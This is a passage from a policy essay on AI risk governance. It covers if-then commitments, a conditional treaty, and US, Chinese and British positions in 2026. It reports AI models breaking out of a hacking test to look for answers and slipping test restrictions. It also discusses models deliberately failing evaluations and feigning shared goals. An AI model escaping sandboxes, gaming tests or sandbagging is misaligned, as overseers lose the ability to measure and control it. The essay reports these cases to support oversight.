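| Legal power to act later | A risk that leaders abuse it | Anyone who trusts the government less than the companies |

Reporting is the least burdensome option. Winter and Bullock say that a rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the administration's reliance on a law about defence production. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

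Governments struggle to hire people who can evaluate AI, because AI companies may pay them many times as much. Britain spends about ten times as much on its AI Security Institute as America spends on its equivalent, but Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. Verification is less advanced than evaluation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that methods built into chips, such as location tracking, need more research and might require governments to modify or phase out chips already in use. Inspections and customs records are more feasible today.

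The legal power to act later is the hardest to agree on. The off switch that MIRI wants governments to build is a much greater power than anything Winter and Bullock recommend. They leave out wider emergency powers, citing a dispute in which the American government appeared to use powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract. They admit that in a real emergency people might want the government to have those wider powers. As protections, they suggest oversight by elected politicians and a rule that officials may use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

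Supporters of a halt can accept nearly everything on this list and still think it leaves out the most important measure, which is delay. In terms of the worked example, Winter and Bullock would fund the research without delaying AI. That works well if the evidence arrives before AI becomes dangerous, but otherwise the government will have raced. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may at some point stop being enough. They prefer not to restrict AI before then because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is weak evidence about extinction, though, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to observe it.

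#### Riding out the arrival of AGI

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a military counterpart in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare for AGI without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend making America's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

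Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes a similar strategy in more detail. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would gather better intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all make itself resilient by hardening, hiding and dispersing its data centres and protecting infrastructure. Mazarr thinks this would suit a world where superintelligence emerges unevenly, in many small steps, and no single moment gives one side total power. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic reason. If AI accidents become common, a country that handles them well could overtake one that got advanced AI first.

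These strategies require expensive spare capacity and dispersed sites, but they would be useful even if AI progress stalled. Aschenbrenner would object that they give up a chance to win. Supporters of a halt have the stronger objection that surviving a rival's attack is very different from surviving a superintelligence that nobody controls. A hardened power grid helps with the first but may do nothing about the second. Hidden and dispersed data centres would also be harder for inspectors to find, so a country that fully followed Mazarr's advice would make a later halt harder to verify.

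### Deciding now what to do later

Governments that disagree about the danger might still agree on what evidence would change their minds. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, proposes promises of the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with a delay if the protections aren't ready. People who expect the capability soon could accept such promises because they would get protections soon, and so could people who expect it never to arrive, because they would give up little beyond the cost of testing.

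Karnofsky's example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He sets the tripwire at a chance of success above roughly 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. A company whose model crossed it could release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and could keep it only if terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. In a later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky suggests six capabilities that might deserve commitments of this kind.

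Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published similar policies by 2024. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a financial interest in how governments treat such policies. But he says voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing for large profits, and that regulation and probably international coordination will eventually be necessary.

The conditional AI safety treaty applies the idea to states. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed it in TIME in 2024. In a forum version, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the signatories would include at least America and China, and the trigger would be getting too close to loss of control. Scholefield and two co-authors worked out the details in 2025. The treaty would require audits of any model above a computing threshold, ideally including military models, and of its developer's security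 and governance. National AI safety institutes would test models during development, and if they judged the risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that development paused.

A commitment aimed at loss of control might read as follows, with the numbers serving only as examples:

- **Trigger.** An AI system can do most of the research needed to build a more capable successor without human direction.
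- **Test.** Every three months, evaluators give each leading developer's best system 20 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a skilled team about a month. They may retrain the system to bring out its full ability. Success on five problems counts as meeting the trigger, so that the warning comes before the capability does.
- **Judge.** Government evaluators from America, China and three other signatories decide within two weeks. Developers have no vote, and if the evaluators can't agree, the trigger counts as met.
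- **Action.** Every signatory makes its developers stop training more capable systems and stop using existing ones for unsupervised AI research. Inspectors check the data centres. Work resumes when a developer convinces the judges that people can keep control of the next system.

The rule for settling disagreements determines who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views. Luca Righetti recommends tests so convincing that failing to act on them would be hard to defend, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that their systems are safe. The sample commitment starts with a test for danger but shifts the burden of proof to developers once the trigger is met.

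A conditional treaty could partly solve the problem of the sceptical rival. A government that puts the risk at 1% might refuse to pause now but agree to pause if a test gives a bad result, because it doesn't expect that result. The timing may also be better now, since CNAS (2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for talks. But if the test does give a bad result, the sceptical government will be as tempted to cheat as it would be today, unless the evidence has changed its mind. The test therefore has to persuade the least worried signatory as well as detect the danger.

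### How these commitments fail

The evidence may come too late, because a system could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Even if it came in time, institutions might not be ready to act on it. Karnofsky suggested in September 2024 that governments might be able to write regulations based on tested commitments in about two years. He also warned that if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough to contain them. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock described frontier development in America as almost entirely unregulated, with the main state laws requiring companies to do little more than publish their own safety policies. Testing more often and setting the trigger earlier both help, though both cause more false alarms.

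People may also move the threshold when AI reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines promises someone might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI systems have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should honour the promises they would have made. That goes too far, because someone in 2020 could easily have chosen a bad trigger, and people should be free to correct one. However, a company under pressure can always claim to be correcting a bad trigger when it is really abandoning its promise.

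A threshold shouldn't be fixed forever either, because it can quickly become outdated. A Californian bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, so the bill would have been nearly obsolete. A sensible compromise would let the judges tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only before a test and with published reasons. Escape clauses need similar limits. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could lapse if a competitor outside the scheme came close to building something more capable. This is understandable, but each company could then point to another as its reason to continue.

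Tests can miss the danger. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in how evaluators phrase a question can greatly change a model's score, and Britain's own institute has said that it can't certify a system as safe. Evaluators can reduce ordinary errors by working hard to draw out a model's abilities, but this helps much less if the system understands that a good score will get it shut down. Running more tests adds little if the system deliberately fails them all. For that reason, the sample commitment lets evaluators retrain the system. A stricter version would also let a developer's internal evidence, such as the share of its research that AI already does, trigger the pause.

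Finally, a compromise can provide neither safety nor speed. Suppose the testing, paperwork and uncertainty do 1 unit of harm if the route is safe, a tenth as much as a needless halt, but the scheme has only a 10% chance of catching a deadly system in time. By the same formula as before, the scheme is worth having only if the danger is more than 4.8% likely, the same threshold as for a full halt that is certain to work. It would then leave nine-tenths of the danger in place, while allowing politicians to say they had dealt with it. Karnofsky accepts that this approach is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risk is huge and close. Someone who already puts the risk above their limit has no reason to wait for a test before asking for a halt.

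## Which assumption do governments act on?

Few governments publish an estimate of the extinction risk, so outsiders have to infer what they believe from what they say and do. Statements are weak evidence because a leader can call for human control of AI without giving anything up. Many safety measures are also weak evidence, because independent testing and better computer security are worthwhile whether or not superintelligence is deadly. Limits on a country's own leading developers are much stronger evidence. A country that imposes them gives up a lot if superintelligence is safe, so its government probably thinks it might not be.

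Carrying on reveals less about what a government believes. Suppose a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and a government thinks a halt would have only a 10% chance of working. By the break-even formula, it should carry on unless the fast route is more than 33% likely to be deadly. A government that puts the danger at 30% would then act the same way as one that puts it at 1%. We can therefore say which assumption a government's policy fits, but not always what its leaders privately believe.

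### The United States

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI. It recommends cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and power plants, and exporting American AI to allies. It doesn't discuss human extinction. It recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. That is a good reason for the research, but a very incomplete one if people might not be able to control AI.

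President Trump has kept to this approach. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Prosecutors mostly act after somebody has broken a law, which can deter a company from selling a dangerous product but can't protect against an accident that kills everyone.

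#### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two leaders discussed AI at three meetings in 2026:

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talk of possibly working together on guardrails | Trump's remarks to reporters |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Official texts from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | News reports and an interview with the US treasury secretary |

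When reporters asked Trump in May what kind of guardrails he meant, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

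The clearest record is from September, when the US and China each published an account of their meeting. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both include a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The quoted passages don't limit what either country may build, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting.

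The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them an "AI Dialogue". The American name can easily mislead, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. China's foreign ministry said it respects the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The two governments have therefore agreed to talk about AI in general, and not necessarily about systems far more capable than people.

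Reports of the November meeting differ on how much the leaders agreed to. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to set up minimum guardrails. In News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), Trump says only that both leaders want to cooperate on safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two more specific versions in an interview the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports from Reuters. One was that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that a human would have to be involved before either side launched a major military operation. The second is much weaker, because a general could approve an operation and leave every later decision to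 AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Even the weaker version goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The weaker version could lower the risk that a machine's mistake starts a war, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a system it couldn't control.

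#### How well the policy fits a race

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This fits the assumption that whoever builds the most capable AI will be able to control it, since a lead would not protect the United States from an American system it could not control.

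However, America still lets China buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence. A government that expected a lead of a few months to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy any advanced chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of them and was probably many years behind in making its own, so he may think the sales are harmless. Still, American policy looks more like ordinary commercial and military rivalry than like Aschenbrenner's all-out race, and it fits least well with a belief that the race could kill everyone.

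### China

China's government has addressed loss of control over AI in its written plans since 2024. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another Reuters report, describes a safety framework issued that September under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator. The framework said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The version published a year later added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then said that a new principle, "preventing loss of control", was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

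Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. That month two OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and got into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theoretical journal Qiushi, compares the models to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but rules out refusing to develop AI and blames the incident on America's market-led approach. Chinese systems have caused similar trouble. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

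#### The Qiushi article

The starkest warning came on 16 November in Qiushi itself, a journal whose purpose is to explain the Party's thinking. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, Qing adds, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Western researchers make a similar argument for a halt.

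The article can be read as a sincere change of view, or at least as a belief that officials are now willing to state in public. The regulator's frameworks support this reading, because they described the same danger two years earlier, when there was less to gain from saying so. Qiushi's website also reprinted the passage 11 days later in a shorter piece, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently didn't regard it as a slip.

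The rest of the article gives some reason to suspect that the warning may also serve China's interests. Qing accuses "certain countries" of treating AI as a security matter, imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and praises a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. If everyone is in danger, China has a stronger case for giving every country a say in the rules and for easing the controls on chips. Caution also hurts China less than America if it slows the country in front. The article came out three days before Xi met Trump, but that proves little either way, because Qiushi always comes out on the 1st and 16th of the month.

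Readers could also make too much of the passage. The warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about forged recordings, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing spends far more space on slow negotiations, incompatible rules and poor countries' lack of computing power. The remedies begin with using AI to help regulators respond faster, an unlikely first step for someone who thinks extinction is close.

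These readings are compatible. A government can believe in a danger and also use it as a bargaining point, as America did with nuclear proliferation. The test of China's sincerity is whether it accepts limits on its own developers.

#### What China does

So far China has limited how companies make and use AI, not how capable it may become. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" among the risks. Users keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China hasn't proposed independent monitors inside its companies, though its standards let developers hire outside assessors.

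Official Chinese writing about development is much more ambitious. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), published in June in a sister journal of Qiushi, describes AI as a new tool of production without a will of its own. Yang worries that treating it as a kind of being could lead to bad strategic decisions, and wants China to move from following other countries' breakthroughs to leading. Yang lists China's advantages as electricity, a complete range of industries and plenty of places to use AI, and its main weakness as advanced chips. The latest five-year plan calls for spreading AI through the whole economy.

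The People's Daily returned to the subject on 1 December, two weeks after the Qiushi article. Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up a safe and controllable system of AI development"), lists loss of control among the dangers and calls for close monitoring of high-risk systems, auditable records, and people ready to take over. Zhang also wants safety technology to advance in step with AI, but proposes to do this by speeding up safety work and doesn't suggest slowing AI down.

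China's conduct fits the assumption that loss of control is possible but that good engineering and supervision can prevent it. Its approach is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's, with more state direction and much more openly expressed concern about the worst case. This approach would be reasonable if AI improved gradually, but the ability to block an agent's improper behaviour might not be enough if the leap in intelligence described in China's own framework happened.

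### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain's government has come closest to saying that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. On 29 November, the leaders of its AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that today's techniques can keep more capable systems safe (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

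Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that humans must always keep control of AI. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he describes a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

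- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The announcement doesn't say whether developers must satisfy the first guardrail before building a more capable system or only treat it as a goal. If they must satisfy it first, the institute's letter implies that they would have to stop, because nobody can yet show that such a system will do what people want. If it is only a goal, everyone can sign it and carry on as before. The announcement asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with testing, but it doesn't propose a halt or a slowdown.

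The money and laws Burnham announced are mostly for resilience. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A cyber security bill will cover data centres and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures are consistent with a government that takes the danger seriously but hasn't decided to make large sacrifices to avoid it.

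Burnham may have avoided asking for a halt because Britain couldn't enforce one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and Britain can't order America or China to stop. A compact weak enough for both to sign might still give Britain some influence over what comes next. But governments might sign it and think they had done enough.

### States that cannot build superintelligence

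Most countries are in a worse position than Britain. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. A country without its own frontier developers can't win an AI race or stop one alone, but the outcome will still affect it.

#### If the winner can control it

If superintelligence can be controlled, these countries need access to it and some protection from its owner. Their best time to bargain is before anyone builds it, while the leaders in AI still need things from others. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country with a superintelligence might soon find a substitute, and the Netherlands would lose its leverage.

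Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. The United States led Intelsat, which began building a global satellite network in the 1960s, but other countries invested in it, used the satellites and had votes. America held most of the votes at first and later accepted a smaller share. A similar AGI project would give middle powers a claim they could cite, instead of a promise of generosity. But AGI, unlike satellites, might let America overpower its partners if they voted against it, so they would also need some control over the data centres or over who could use the finished system.

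China offers a different kind of access, through open models and the new organisation in Shanghai. Accepting help from one superpower may annoy the other. America's new chip rules already apply to data centres in other countries if Chinese companies rent computing power there.

#### If nobody can control it

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori et al.) considers what happens to middle powers if the superpowers race without any agreement. A middle power that relies on an ally needs that ally to win without provoking a devastating war, keep control of the AI it builds, and respect the middle power's independence even though nothing forces it to.

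Suppose the ally has a 60% chance of winning, an 80% chance of avoiding a major war if it wins, a 90% chance of then keeping control, and a 70% chance of respecting its partner afterwards. The chance that everything goes well is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 30%. Even if the ally were certain to keep control, that chance would rise only to about 34%. So a country that can't win has reason to want an agreement between the superpowers even if it doubts that superintelligence could kill everyone.

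A middle power should also accept less extinction risk than a superpower, since it faces the same danger for a smaller share of the benefits. In the earlier race model, where extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, a superpower prefers a joint pause to building superintelligence alone once the risk passes 10%. A country that expects only a tenth of the winner's gain should prefer that nobody builds it once the risk passes about 1.1%. If the country expects the winner to dominate it, it should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, whatever the risk.

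The two strategies conflict. If a middle power bargains successfully for half of the winner's gain, its own limit rises from 1.1% to about 5.3%, and it has less reason to press for restraint. A superpower that wanted to race could therefore weaken an opposing coalition by offering its members generous access one at a time.

A coalition could bind the superpowers only if they stood to lose by refusing its terms. Its members could make chip-making equipment, investment and access to their markets depend on accepting inspections and limits. Few countries could do this alone, and a superpower might retaliate against the first to try. The threat would also be weaker against a country that expects superintelligence to make it rich and self-sufficient within ten years. Before they have such a coalition, middle powers can still help by testing models, developing ways to verify an agreement and hosting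 the talks. Burnham has made a start by offering to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries.

### Why conduct may lag behind belief

American leaders say little about extinction and do little about it, so their words and actions largely match. The mismatch is larger in China and Britain. Comparing the three countries helps to distinguish between several possible explanations.

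Distrust is the most obvious obstacle to a pause. The United States and China each describe the other's AI as a weapon. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and Bessent has made a similar complaint about Chinese models. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported analysts' view that the two countries share a risk but remain competitors. If distrust is the real obstacle, we should expect governments to spend heavily on ways to check each other's compliance. But the September texts provide for talks about incidents, not inspections of data centres.

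Elections discourage leaders from making sacrifices now for safety later. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a halt could hurt voters while he was in office, and he would get no credit for preventing a disaster in 2032. But elections can't be the whole explanation, because China's leaders face no competitive national election and haven't slowed AI development either.

Commercial pressure affects all three governments. America's AI companies are a large part of its advantage over China, China wants AI to raise productivity, and Burnham wants jobs and growth as well as safety. This would explain why governments prefer to regulate how companies use AI rather than how capable it may become. It doesn't explain a refusal to discuss limits that would apply equally to every country's companies, since no rival could then take the business.

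**Doubt that the danger is near** may best explain China's policy. A government can sincerely believe that a superintelligence might threaten human survival and still see no reason to slow down today's tools. Yang's account of AI as a productive tool would then describe the present, while Qing's warning about an intelligence explosion would concern a later decade. This explanation fits Britain less well, because Burnham thinks the tipping point may be close. Britain's weakness is the more likely reason, since the risk would barely change if Britain halted alone.

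Asking governments for a conditional commitment would be a good way to find out which explanation is right. A government that doubts only the timing should be willing to promise now that it will stop if a test shows that AI can improve itself without human direction. One that distrusts its rival would ask for inspections first, and one that puts commercial gain ahead of the danger would probably refuse both. An early opportunity to ask is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before then.
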